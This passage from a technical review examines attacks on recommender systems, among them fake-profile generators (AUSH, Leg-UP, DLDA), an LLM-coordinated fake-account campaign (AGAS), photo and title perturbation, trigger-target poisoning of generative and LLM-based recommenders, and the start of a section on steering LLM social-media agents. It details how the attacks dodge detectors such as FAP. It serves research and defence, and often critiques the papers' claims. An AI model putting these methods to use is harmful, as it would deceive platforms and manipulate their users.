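An attacker usually wants a cheap attack that reaches the right people and escapes notice, but the attacks described so far mostly prioritise one of these aims. The segment attack reaches a chosen audience, but a simple detector can spot it because it gives every filler item one star. UBA divides fake profiles carefully among target users, but their disguise depends on the attack used to fill them in. In 2020, *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* proposed AUSH (augmented shilling) to combine the aims. On one dataset, AUSH promoted items better than the older attacks, favoured the chosen users and stayed closer to real profiles. Its results elsewhere are much less consistent, and it is not designed to save money. Later attacks improved on its promotion and sometimes its disguise, but they have hardly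 been tested on target groups.

### Real profiles as templates

AUSH picks a real user at random as a template, keeps some of that user's ratings as filler and deletes the rest. A neural network called the generator then adds ratings for the selected items, and the target item gets five stars. Suppose the author of the children's fantasy book uses a customer called Dana as a template (the ratings are invented):

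| | Cookbook | Thriller | Travel guide | Biography | Harry Potter 1 | Harry Potter 2 | Her book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's real profile | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| What AUSH keeps | 4 | 2 | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| Fake profile | 4 | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The fake profile keeps Dana's preference for cookbooks over thrillers, whereas random and average profiles reflect no particular taste. AUSH normally chooses filler items at random from those the template user has rated. In one test, favouring items with high average ratings raised the hit ratio among in-segment users from 22.3 to 27.4 percent.

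### Three losses and a fixed budget

The generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The other half, the discriminator $D$, receives real and fake profiles and estimates the probability that each is real. AUSH trains the two networks in turn on

$$\min_G \max_D \; \big( H + L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{shill}} \big)$$

$$H = \mathbb{E}\,[\log D(\text{real})] + \mathbb{E}\,[\log(1 - D(\text{fake}))]$$

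$$L_{\text{recon}} = \sum_{j \in T} (\hat x_j - x_j)^2, \qquad L_{\text{shill}} = \sum_{j \in S} (5 - \hat x_j)^2$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the generator's rating for selected item $j$, $x_j$ is the template user's own rating, and $S$ is the set of selected items. $T$ contains the selected items that the template user has rated, plus a random sample of those she hasn't, which count as 0.

The adversarial loss $H$ and the reconstruction loss $L_{\text{recon}}$ both help disguise the fake profiles. If the discriminator gives a fake profile a 20 percent chance of being real, the fake part of $H$ is log 0.8, or −0.22. The generator is trained to lower this term, which falls to log 0.4, or −0.92, if the profile improves enough to raise that chance to 60 percent. The reconstruction loss keeps the new ratings close to the template user's real ratings.

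The shilling loss $L_{\text{shill}}$ does the targeting, by pulling every selected item towards five stars so that the profile resembles people who love those items. Dana gave the first Harry Potter book a 3, so the reconstruction loss pulls towards 3, the shilling loss pulls towards 5, and their sum is smallest at 4. For the second book, which she hasn't rated, the shilling loss alone would produce a 5. If the training sample included her blank, the best compromise would be 2.5. (The generator uses the same parameters for all templates, so its real output would be less exact.)

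None of these losses includes a recommender or the target item's predicted rating. AUSH therefore needs no surrogate model, but its training doesn't test whether the profiles work. It is close to a segment attack with borrowed filler and learned ratings. According to the paper, AUSH becomes the segment attack if the attacker fixes the filler at the lowest rating and the selected items at the highest.

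The attacker sets AUSH's budget by choosing the number of fake profiles and the number of filler items in each, and AUSH doesn't look for a cheaper combination that would work as well. The experiments always used 50 fake profiles. Including the selected and target items, each profile had 94 ratings on MovieLens 100K (90 of them filler), 38 on the film site FilmTrust (35 filler) and 6 on Amazon's car products (4 filler). Under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, 50 surviving accounts would cost about $964 with 94 ratings each and $84 with 6, not counting purchases and data.

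### The test on MovieLens

The researchers attacked four models. NMF is matrix factorisation restricted to non-negative numbers, and NNMF replaces its multiplication with a neural network. The user autoencoder works on rows of the ratings table, and the item autoencoder works on columns. The attacks promoted five random items and, separately, five items with at most one to three ratings, depending on the dataset. Users were in-segment if they had given every selected item four or five stars.

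These results are for attacks on the item autoencoder on MovieLens 100K, averaged over both kinds of target. DCGAN and WGAN are general-purpose GANs designed for images. The last column measures how far fake profiles are from real ones.

| Attack | HR@10, in-segment users | HR@10, all users | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 22.3% | 16.8% | 0.0121 |
| AUSH without the adversarial loss | 23.5% | 18.5% | – |
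| AUSH with the reconstruction loss only | 14.5% | 14.4% | – |
| AUSH with the adversarial loss only | 6.4% | 8.8% | – |
| Average attack | 7.5% | 10.7% | 0.0545 |
| Segment attack | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.0801 |
| DCGAN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1130 |
| WGAN | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0.1160 |

AUSH reached about three times as many in-segment users as the average attack. Tests with some losses removed show that the targeting comes from the shilling loss. With the reconstruction loss alone, the hit ratio was almost the same for in-segment users as for everyone. Adding the shilling loss raised it by nine percentage points for in-segment users and by four points overall. The adversarial loss then lowered it by about one point for in-segment users, which is acceptable if that loss makes the accounts harder to find.

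### Where the advantage disappears

Four victim models, three datasets and two kinds of target give 24 comparisons of HR@10 among in-segment users. AUSH came first in seven of the eight on MovieLens, five of the eight on FilmTrust and only two of the eight on car products. The segment attack won six of the ten comparisons that AUSH lost. Against the user autoencoder on car products, it put the random targets in front of 77.9 percent of in-segment users, compared with 1.7 percent for AUSH. (For WGAN against the user autoencoder, the paper prints identical figures for both kinds of target, so those results are unreliable, but they don't affect this count.)

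How well the targeting works also depends on the victim model. On MovieLens, AUSH raised NNMF's predictions for the random targets by 1.22 stars among in-segment users and by 1.40 among all users, so it affected the intended audience less than users overall. In-segment users had a lower hit ratio than all users in five of the six comparisons on NNMF, but a higher one in all six on the item autoencoder.

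Only the MovieLens test used selected items that belong together. The other two datasets have no categories, so the researchers chose selected items from the most popular ones. An in-segment user in the car products data is therefore someone who liked one popular product. The researchers report removing users with fewer than 15 ratings as too vulnerable, but the 2,928 users in the car data average only seven ratings each, so many such users must have remained.

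The same team's next paper, *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, casts further doubt on the car results. It reports that AUSH reached 80.0 percent of all users against the user autoencoder, whereas the first paper reported 0.5 percent for random targets. The two papers' figures match where they attack the same victim on MovieLens or FilmTrust. A different draw of five target items may explain the discrepancy. If so, the choice of targets matters more on the car data than the choice of attack.

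### Why the general-purpose generators failed

*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* cites the failure of DCGAN and WGAN as evidence that methods from other fields need tailoring for recommenders. But these generators were trained only to turn random noise into something resembling a user profile, not to promote an item.

They also failed at imitation, their only task, since their profiles were further from real ones than those of the random attack. One likely reason is that DCGAN uses convolutions, which detect patterns among neighbouring values. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but films with adjacent numbers, such as 91 and 92, may have nothing in common. It is also unclear how the target item was rated. The first paper says that every method gave it the top rating, but the team's next paper says that DCGAN and WGAN generated its rating.

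A later experiment suggests that the missing objective mattered a lot. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* combined a Wasserstein GAN, the same type as WGAN, with real templates and a loss that rewards promotion. On MovieLens 100K, the attack put the target item in the top five for 21.6 percent of users, compared with 8.6 percent for an ordinary GAN with the same kind of loss. General-purpose training can therefore work in a recommender attack when the loss includes the attacker's goal.

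### How well hidden were the AUSH profiles?

The first AUSH paper calls the attack "virtually undetectable" by a leading detector. It describes tests with both supervised and unsupervised detectors but reports results for only one, the unsupervised method FAP, which spreads suspicion between accounts through the items they share. FAP did worse against AUSH than against the older attacks. In the team's next paper, FAP found 18 percent of AUSH profiles on MovieLens 100K, 32 percent on FilmTrust and 7 percent on the car data. On MovieLens that is about nine of the 50 fake accounts. All 50 gave five stars to the same obscure film, so an operator who found those nine could look for the rest among the other accounts that rated it highly.

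The distance measure is weaker evidence. For each film, the researchers compared the shares of real and fake users who gave it each rating or left it blank, then averaged the differences over all 1,682 films. A program that filled in each film independently, matching the real users' shares, would score close to zero even if no real person would have the tastes in its profiles. The target film also has little effect on the average. If every fake user rated it and almost no real user did, this would add only 2/1,682, or about 0.0012, to the distance.

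Neither test checks for copying. The borrowed ratings also stay in Dana's own profile, so a fake MovieLens profile has 90 ratings identical to one real user's. Two real people would essentially never match this closely. An operator could easily find the fakes by comparing accounts in pairs, though four matching ratings in the car data would be very weak evidence. The discriminator gives no protection against such a search because it evaluates one profile at a time.

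### Training against a surrogate

Leg-UP, the successor to AUSH, still starts from real templates, but its generator also rewrites the filler ratings. Unlike AUSH, it tests whether the profiles work, using a loss that measures how highly a surrogate recommender ranks the target item for real users. As in Tang and colleagues' attack, the surrogate is WRMF and the gradient passes through training, though only through the last step.

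Leg-UP also learns how to convert the generator's output into star ratings. AUSH applied one rounding rule to all fake users after training, which could undo some of what the generator had learned. Leg-UP learns separate cut-offs for each fake user during training, so the generator can adapt to them. An output of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 can become five stars from a generous user and four from a picky one. On MovieLens, the learned cut-offs raised the hit ratio on all six victim models but also raised FAP's recall from 16 to 36 percent.

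*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* tested Leg-UP on seven datasets and six victim models with 50 fake profiles. Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 in 30 of 42 cases, and Tang and colleagues' attack had the highest in two. The segment attack had the highest in eight, which is remarkable for a rule from 2005. Unlike DCGAN, Tang and colleagues' method has an attack objective, so it allows a fairer comparison with a general poisoning method. The comparison still puts their attack at a disadvantage, because they designed it for clicks and found that it worked better with more steps unrolled.

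The table shows the published hit ratios, averaged over the six victim models, and the share of fake profiles that FAP caught. The last two columns are for Leg-UP without its discriminator.

| Dataset | AUSH, HR@10 | AUSH, fakes caught | Leg-UP, HR@10 | Leg-UP, fakes caught | No discriminator, HR@10 | No discriminator, fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 22.9% | 18.3% | 42.2% | 36.4% | 55.4% | 45.7% |
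| FilmTrust | 52.5% | 32.4% | 64.7% | 35.5% | 70.3% | 45.3% |
| Car products | 54.4% | 6.6% | 52.0% | 1.8% | 36.8% | 2.0% |

On the two film datasets, each gain in promotion came with a higher rate of detection. Leg-UP nearly doubled AUSH's average hit ratio on MovieLens, but FAP detected twice as many of its profiles. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that Leg-UP "consistently produces virtually undetectable injections". On the car data, the discriminator made the attack more effective on every victim model and slightly harder to detect, so promotion and disguise don't always conflict. However, profiles of four ratings give FAP little data for detection, whatever the attacker does.

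The budget tests also only partly support the paper's conclusion that more fake profiles make Leg-UP more effective. On FilmTrust, increasing the number from 25 to 75 raised the hit ratio from 10 to 62 percent, and MovieLens showed a smaller gain. But on the three Amazon datasets, 38 profiles did better than 50 or 64. Longer profiles could also hurt. Raising the profile size on FilmTrust from 36 to 50 ratings cut the hit ratio from 45 to 18 percent. A smaller attack might therefore be both cheaper and more effective, but Leg-UP has no way to find the right size before the attack.

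To aim Leg-UP at a target group, the attacker counts only that group's users in the attack loss. When the researchers tried this on the car data, it always raised the hit ratio among those users and generally beat the segment attack. They didn't report the effect on other users, so the test doesn't show that the attack was more selective. Like the AUSH test on this data, it also has the weakness of defining the target group by one popular product.

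### Adding an age and an occupation

Some recommenders also use side features, such as a user's age, gender or occupation. A fake account should therefore have side features that fit its ratings. The 2025 extension of Leg-UP takes side features from real users and generates ratings to match. Its discriminator checks whether the ratings are believable for a person with those features.

The test used MovieLens 100K and 50 fake users with at most 36 ratings each, well below Leg-UP's 90. Before the attack, none of the five target films was in any user's top five. For the film with the best results, the new generator reached 56.9 percent of users and the original reached 29.9 percent. FAP detected 18 percent of the new generator's fake users and 16 percent of the original's. Both generators handled side features in this comparison, so the gain comes from the new generator and its training. *Shilling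 Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* doesn't test whether fake users with unsuitable side features would have done worse.

The attack transfers poorly between recommenders. It reached 13.4 percent of users on a neural recommender that merges ratings and side features at the start, but only 0.5 percent on one that also gives side features a separate route to the prediction. It was ineffective on recommenders that use only ratings. An attacker therefore has to know how the service handles side features, which outsiders can rarely see.

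In one of the paper's smaller experiments, which used no side features, the researchers drew templates from clusters of users who liked the target film instead of choosing them at random. For one version of the generator, this raised the hit ratio from 13.1 to 21.0 percent, but it also raised the share of fakes that FAP caught from 29 to 78 percent. Templates from people with similar tastes produce similar fakes. An attacker who wants to reach a narrow audience has good reason to choose such templates, so targeting and disguise can conflict sharply.

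### Spreading the fake users out

Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, tried to prevent this kind of clustering. Their attack, DLDA, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It first trains a recommender on a random quarter of the interactions, which gives each user a vector, and then blends each vector $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

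$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

The share of noise grows with the step $t$. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, for example, the result is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise so that the program can remove it. To make a fake user, DLDA starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the target item's vector and the vector of a real user who clicked that item.

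An extra loss pushes the network's internal vectors $m_i$ for different users apart:

$$L_{\text{disp}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{i \ne j} \left[ \exp\left( -\frac{\|m_i - m_j\|^2}{\tau} \right) \right]$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, a pair of identical vectors contributes 1 to the average, and a pair at a squared distance of 1 contributes 0.14. DLDA finally scores every item against the new user's vector and turns the highest-scoring ones into clicks. It draws the number of clicks from a Poisson distribution, so profiles vary in length, though less than real ones do. With a mean of 59, the average for real users in the MovieLens 100K data used here, a profile would rarely have fewer than 40 or more than 80 clicks.

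DLDA requires less knowledge than AUSH, only a quarter of the data, and promotes target items more effectively. With fake users equal to 1 percent of real ones, it had a higher HR@50 for unpopular targets than AUSH and every other attack in all 15 combinations of three datasets and five victim models. The gains are often small in absolute terms. Against LightGCN on MovieLens 100K, its hit ratio was 2.20 percent, compared with 1.58 for AUSH, 1.78 for the bandwagon attack and 1.01 with no attack. The difference between DLDA and the bandwagon attack is about four of the 942 users.

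Even these counts are uncertain. The paper defines a hit as a user who sees at least one target item. Under that definition, NDCG, which gives less credit for lower positions, can't exceed the hit ratio, but the reported NDCG is higher for most attacks on MovieLens-1M. The researchers may have computed the hit ratio differently.

The evidence on disguise is mixed. Qiao and colleagues compared fake and real users on six scores from anomaly detectors and other statistics. DLDA's average was closer to that of real users than AUSH's on five of the six, but CLeaR, an attack the researchers criticise as easy to detect, was closer than DLDA on five. CLeaR's profiles vary too much, however. DLDA's vary too little, and on one measure of distance from the centre of the population, the variance among its fake users was about a twelfth of that among real users. All these figures come from nine fake accounts,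 or 1 percent of the users, and the paper doesn't report how many a detector would have caught.

Spreading the fake users out makes the attack less effective on sparse data. On Douban, a set of Chinese film ratings, removing the extra loss that spreads them out gave the highest hit ratio for the target items, because the fake users then bunched together and reinforced one another.

### Accounts that take turns

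In all these attacks, the attacker prepares every profile before injecting any. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to run the campaign in up to 18 rounds. In this system, called AGAS, a coordinator assigns each fake account a role for the round. Some accounts explore how the recommender responds, some rate ordinary items to build a history, a few promote the target, and the rest do nothing. The coordinator monitors the lists that the service shows to the fake accounts and slows the campaign if the target stops rising or the service seems to discard their ratings.

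AGAS achieved an HR@10 3.5 to 4.9 times as high as AUSH's across ten combinations of dataset and victim model with unpopular targets. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens 100K, AGAS put the target in the top ten for 4.0 percent of users, compared with 1.1 percent for AUSH. Both attacks used the same number of accounts, but AGAS had more information because it can adjust to the recommender's behaviour, which AUSH never observes.

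In the paper's main results on MovieLens 100K, AGAS reached almost three times as many users as AgentAttack, an earlier attack that also uses a language model. In another table, where both attacks ran on the same language model, AGAS was only about 17 to 20 percent ahead. The models ranged from the small Gemma 2 2B to Claude Opus 4.5.

AGAS also needs no training. Nguyen and colleagues report that it took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens to get a target into the top ten, while AgentAttack needed millions of tokens. That time was measured in a simulation that responds at once. On a service that retrained its recommender weekly, 18 rounds would take more than four months, and the accounts would have to last that long. Neither AGAS nor DLDA was tested on reaching a chosen audience.

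AGAS appeared much harder to detect than earlier attacks in a test on MovieLens 100K that didn't include AUSH. Five detectors were right about 80 to 94 percent of the time against the earlier attacks, but only 36 to 40 percent of the time against AGAS. Random guessing would do better than that if half the accounts were fake, and the published precision and recall imply that roughly half were. They also imply that one detector, BaseDetect, flagged 35 percent of the fakes and 58 percent of the real users. The same arithmetic suggests that only about 35 percent of the accounts were fake when BaseDetect faced the earlier attacks, so the comparison may not be like for like.

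A detector that is wrong this consistently still provides information. Reversing BaseDetect's verdicts would catch 65 percent of the AGAS accounts and wrongly flag 42 percent of real users. That is far too many false alarms for practical use, but it means the fakes differ from real users by looking too normal. Similarly, one detector tested on the side-feature attack ranked a fake user as more suspicious than a real one only about 30 percent of the time, so the reversed ranking would be right about 70 percent of the time. DLDA's fake users also sit closer to the centre of the population than real people do. Detectors that look only for unusual accounts will miss such profiles, but one that also checks for suspiciously typical accounts might find some of them.

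## What changes when the recommender reads or generates content?

The attacks so far mostly add entries to the ratings table, where the smallest possible change is a whole rating or click. Many services also analyze the content of the items, which an attacker can change in much smaller steps. The writer of the children's fantasy book can alter the cover she chose and the description she wrote without opening any fake accounts. Large shops and video sites rely on sellers to supply this material because they can't photograph and describe millions of items themselves. Attackers can therefore once again use the small changes that fool image classifiers and language models.

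### Retouching a product photo

A visually-aware recommender passes each product photo through an image network, usually a public one that its developers trained on millions of pictures. The network turns the photo of item $i$ into a list of numbers $f_i$. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, attacked two such recommenders. One was VBPR, which predicts Ann's score as

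$$s_{u,i} = p_u \cdot q_i + v_u \cdot (E f_i)$$

The first part is ordinary matrix factorisation. In the second, $v_u$ describes Ann's visual taste and $E$ is a matrix that the recommender learns.

An attacker who knew every number in this formula could apply the gradient-sign attack to the photo. An outsider can't see $v_u$ or $E$, but she can download the image network if she knows which one the service uses. The chain rule separates what she knows from what she doesn't:

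$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\, \text{pixels}} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial f} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial\, \text{pixels}}$$

She can compute the last factor on her own machine. To estimate $\partial s / \partial f$, she uploads slightly altered photos and sees how the score changes. Suppose $f$ has only two numbers. One altered photo raises the first number by 0.1 and the score by 0.02, and another raises both numbers by 0.1 and the score by 0.01. The score therefore rises by 0.2 per unit of the first number and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second.

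The real list has 2,048 numbers, so an exact solution would take 2,048 uploads for every step of the attack. Cohen and colleagues used 32 or 64 uploads per step and chose the smallest slopes that fitted the results. This approximation worked better than the exact solution, which fitted its particular set of uploads too closely and made the attack fail.

Services usually show a ranking rather than a score, so Cohen and colleagues replaced the score with $1 - r/N$, where $r$ is the item's rank among $N$ items. This is crude, but the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the scale doesn't matter. To see Ann's ranking, the attacker opens an account that copies her history and uses it only to read recommendations.

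Each step moved every pixel value by at most 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack stopped after 20 steps because further steps gave the plain backgrounds of product photos an unnatural texture. The total shift of up to 20 is about 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale, eleven times the change that made GoogLeNet misclassify the panda image, so the paper's term "human-imperceptible" is somewhat overstated.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen item entered a randomly chosen user's top 20 under VBPR after 640 photo uploads. This almost never happened before the attack.

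| What the attacker sees | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 91% | 60% |
| Predicted scores | 58% | 27% |
| The full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| The top 1 percent of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

These are large effects for a clothing catalogue of 455,412 items. The attack worked even on electronics, where photos improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2 percent. Oddly, an attacker on electronics who saw only the top of the ranking did almost twice as well as one who saw all of it. Each figure comes from only 100 user-item pairs, so the figures are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't explain it either.

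Reaching many users at once was much harder, because a change that raised the item's score for one user often lowered it for others. An attacker who targeted all users but saw only the top 1 percent of the ranking reached about 1.6 percent of them. On the clothing data, that is still about 2,000 people, and the attacker used no fake ratings to influence the model.

The main difficulty is the number of uploads. An item usually has one main photo at a time, so the attacker must wait for the service to process each version before trying the next. If that took a day, 640 uploads would take 21 months. Cohen and colleagues also tried the simpler method of giving an item the photo of the most popular product in its category. This didn't work, because although the item rose by thousands of places on average, it hardly ever reached anyone's top 20.

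### Changing the picture and the words together

Some newer recommenders read an item's text as well as its picture. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *VENOMREC*, attacked VIP5, which builds on a small language model called T5. It receives a user's history as a sequence of words and image features and generates recommendations from it. Guan and colleagues argue that altering only the words has little effect because the unaltered picture still indicates what the product is, and the reverse. Their attack changes both:

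1. The attacker takes bestsellers from the target's category and computes their average representation with public image and language models. This is where she wants the target to end up.
2. She finds the words and parts of the picture to which those models give the most weight.
3. She alters the picture features within a fixed limit, then swaps words for others that bring the target closer to the bestsellers, and repeats both steps.
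4. She puts the altered item into the histories of the accounts she controls, and the service fine-tunes its recommender on the result.

The attacker can't see the victim's parameters but knows which public models it builds on. She controls 0.1 percent of users, or 39 accounts in the Amazon clothing data. The targets came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. VENOMREC put them in the top 20 for 72 percent of users on clothing, 58 percent on sports goods and 87 percent on toys. On clothing, the best of ten competing attacks reached 13 percent, and a method that replaces influential words with synonyms reached 2 percent.

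Guan and colleagues also built up the attack one part at a time on the clothing data:

| Parts of the attack | HR@5 | HR@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake histories that pair the unaltered target with popular items | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| Altered picture features added | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Altered text added, chosen separately | 7.2% | 56.2% |
| Picture and text altered in coordination | 11.6% | 71.7% |

Coordination clearly helped, but more than a third of the final HR@20 came from fake histories alone, which is essentially the old bandwagon idea. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that fake interactions have limited influence on such recommenders. On a larger version of T5, inserting the target at random positions in users' histories reached 95.4 percent of users on the toys data, compared with 96.5 percent for VENOMREC.

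The hit ratios may also overstate the success of every attack in the comparison. Without an attack, the recommender placed the item a user chose next in its top 20 for 34 percent of users. That rate would be extraordinarily high if the recommender had ranked all 23,033 products, so the test probably ranked only a short list of candidates for each user, which makes the top 20 much easier to reach.

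The evidence on disguise is weaker than Guan and colleagues suggest. On clothing, their measure of similarity between an item's picture and its text fell from 0.031 to 0.003 after the attack. By their own definition, this means that picture and text match less well, yet they present the lower figure as a sign of coherence. Another measure is how closely the changes to picture and text align, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.0003 on toys, where the attack worked best, so a shared direction can't explain the attack's success there.

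The attack also altered image features extracted in advance, so a seller would still have to find a photo that produces the altered features. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, worked back to actual pixels.

The most worrying result is that the attack transferred to DiffMM, a recommender with a quite different design from VIP5. It put its targets in the top 20 for 63 to 90 percent of DiffMM users. Its success on VIP5 is not surprising, because VIP5 uses the same public models as the attacker.

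### When the model and its instructions are hidden

A language model used as a recommender receives a written instruction, or prompt, along with the titles of items in the user's history. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows neither the model nor the prompt. She sees 20 percent of the interactions, can query the recommender a limited number of times, and can open fake accounts equal to 2 percent of the real users. She can also edit her own item's title.

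The attacker first has a general language model guess the victim recommender's prompt from examples of histories and the items that followed them. A program scores the guesses, combines and varies the best ones, and stops when the score no longer improves. The attacker then uses the best prompt to train a small surrogate model on the visible data and the victim's outputs for slightly altered histories.

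Next, a language model rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and items that the surrogate often recommends. The new title has to stay close to the old one in meaning and keep a minimum share of its words. The rewrite in the paper's example mostly adds ordinary product details. If those details are true, the attack is hard to distinguish from competent copywriting. A language model that audits accounts by reading item titles, as SemanticShield does, would also read any text the seller put in them.

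Finally, the attacker generates fake histories. Each starts with a popular item, and the attacker then repeatedly adds the candidate item that makes the history most similar to an average real one. The target item is always among the candidates, but the rule as described does not guarantee that it will be chosen.

The victim was a language model with about three times as many parameters as the surrogate, and the targets were five of the least popular items in each dataset. On Amazon beauty products, the attack raised HR@10 from 0.0105 to 0.0405 percent. Zhao and colleagues report this as a roughly 3.9-fold improvement, which is an increase from about 4 to 16 of 40,226 users. The attack used about 800 fake accounts to reach these 12 additional users. At nine clicks per account, and under the earlier cost assumptions, it would cost about $150 per additional user, before any purchases.

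On book data from Goodreads, no target entered anyone's top ten. On Steam, a games shop, about three users out of 29,876 saw one. A much simpler attack, which misspells a word in the title and adds random fake histories, reached about 13 users on the beauty data, so all the work on the prompt and the surrogate gained three or four more. (As with DLDA, the reported NDCG for beauty products is higher than the hit ratio, so these counts are approximate.)

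Zhao and colleagues conclude that such recommenders are highly vulnerable even when the operator protects the model and the prompt. Their figures support a more modest conclusion, that an outsider can influence the recommender but gains almost nothing with this budget. The gap between their results and VENOMREC's is very large. The attacker's knowledge of the victim's public components may explain part of it, and the way each team ranked items may explain much of the rest, so the two sets of hit ratios shouldn't be compared directly.

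### Recommenders that write an item's code

A generative recommender doesn't score every item in the catalogue. It gives each item a short code and writes the code of the next item one token at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence. Similar items tend to share the first part of their codes. With three tokens $c_1, c_2, c_3$, the probability of recommending an item after history $H$ is

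$$P(c_1 \mid H) \cdot P(c_2 \mid H, c_1) \cdot P(c_3 \mid H, c_1, c_2)$$

An item's probability is the product of its three factors, so factors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.06. The program keeps several promising partial codes at each step and turns the best complete codes into a list. Because the history is ordered, an attacker can try to teach the model that one item follows another.

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) did this with fake histories that end in a popular item, the trigger, followed by the target. In a preliminary experiment on Amazon's industrial and scientific products, fake histories made up 1 percent of the training data, and each began with random items. Among users whose latest item was the trigger, the share with the target in their top ten recommendations rose by 43.3 percentage points when the fake histories included the trigger, and by 0.1 points when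 they didn't.

A simple example can explain this contrast. Suppose 200 real shoppers bought a popular measuring tool and then bought 150 different products between them. If 100 fake histories go from the tool to the same clamp, the clamp becomes by far the most common next purchase. A recommender that only counted which item follows which would also recommend the clamp. The main experiments cover only generative recommenders, so they don't show that generating item codes makes a system more vulnerable than scoring items does.

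The fans who promoted a song in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's study used the same principle, but they placed it after rare songs, where the model had little other data. A popular trigger has more competition but leads to more people. Even so, the hit ratio covers only users who have just reached the trigger. In a bookshop with 10,000 users, 50 of whom last clicked the trigger, a lift of 43 points reaches about 21 people. (Others will pass through the trigger later.)

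The full attack also chooses the items that come before the trigger, called the prefix $Q$. It looks for prefixes that real users are likely to have and that often lead to the trigger. The attacker can't observe either directly, so she queries the recommender and uses two signals. Decoding alignment is the trigger's rank $r$ in the list that the recommender returns after the prefix. Prefix popularity is how often the prefix's items appear in all the lists she has collected. The attack combines them as

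$$U(Q) = \phi(r)^{w_r} \cdot \text{pop}(Q)^{w_p}$$

where $\phi$ falls as the rank gets worse and the weights $w_r$ and $w_p$ set the importance of each signal. The attack then gives each prefix a share of the fake histories proportional to $e^{U(Q)/\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ concentrates them on the best prefixes and a large one spreads them out. For prefixes with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the first gets about 55 times as many histories as the second if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but only 2.2 times as many if it is 0.5.

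The table gives the rise in the top-ten hit ratio, in percentage points. Every method used the same trigger and target as its ending, so only the prefixes differ. MicroLens is a dataset of short videos.

| Dataset | Fake share of training data | Random prefixes | Best competing method | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
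| Office products | 0.5% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 11.3 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing prefixes carefully helped most when the budget was small. On office products with a 1 percent budget, careful choice made almost no difference, and random prefixes did slightly better in the top three and top five. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from the trigger. On MicroLens, doubling the number of fake histories didn't help.

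The test may also have used as few as 75 histories, since many of the competing methods' results on industrial products are multiples of 1/75. If so, the 14-point advantage at 0.5 percent is a difference of about ten histories.

Both signals, rank and popularity, seem necessary. On office products at 0.5 percent, choosing prefixes by both raised the top-three hit ratio by 16.6 points, compared with 11.2 for rank alone and 4.8 for popularity alone. Random prefixes raised it by 10.0, so using popularity alone was worse than choosing at random. On MicroLens, collecting the signals with only 100 queries gave nearly the full effect. However, a real service may not accept made-up histories as queries, and the attacker would then need an account for each history.

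Zhang and colleagues tested whether an operator could detect the fake accounts, but not whether any defence would reduce the attack's effect. They set FAP, a detector that spreads suspicion between accounts through shared items, to flag 1 percent of real users. It caught between 0 and 1.2 percent of the fakes, which is no better than flagging accounts at random. In the recommender's internal representations, their fake histories were also harder to tell from real ones than bandwagon histories were.

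But neither test checks for the repeated pair of items that the attack relies on. Every fake history contains the same two items in the same order, so an operator who counted such pairs would see the count for one pair jump from almost zero to hundreds. The attacker could hide this by using many triggers, but the link to each would be weaker.

### When the user is a software agent

People have begun to let software agents based on language models run their social media accounts, including deciding which posts to like. An attacker can try to influence such an agent through its recommendations. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied this on a simulated platform adapted from OASIS, a social media simulator. The platform compares each post $p$ with the user's profile $u$ and with $L$, the set of the five posts she liked most recently:

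$$\text{score}(p) = \cos(u, p) \left( 1 + \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{q \in L} \cos(p, q) \right)$$

Here $\cos$ is the similarity between the lists of numbers that represent two texts, with a maximum of 1. Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to Ann's profile and 0.60 to her recent likes. It scores 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28. A planted post has a lower similarity to her profile, 0.72, but a higher similarity to her recent likes, 0.90. It scores 0.72 × 1.90 = 1.37 and ranks higher. Each like therefore lets posts slightly further from her stated interests rank higher.

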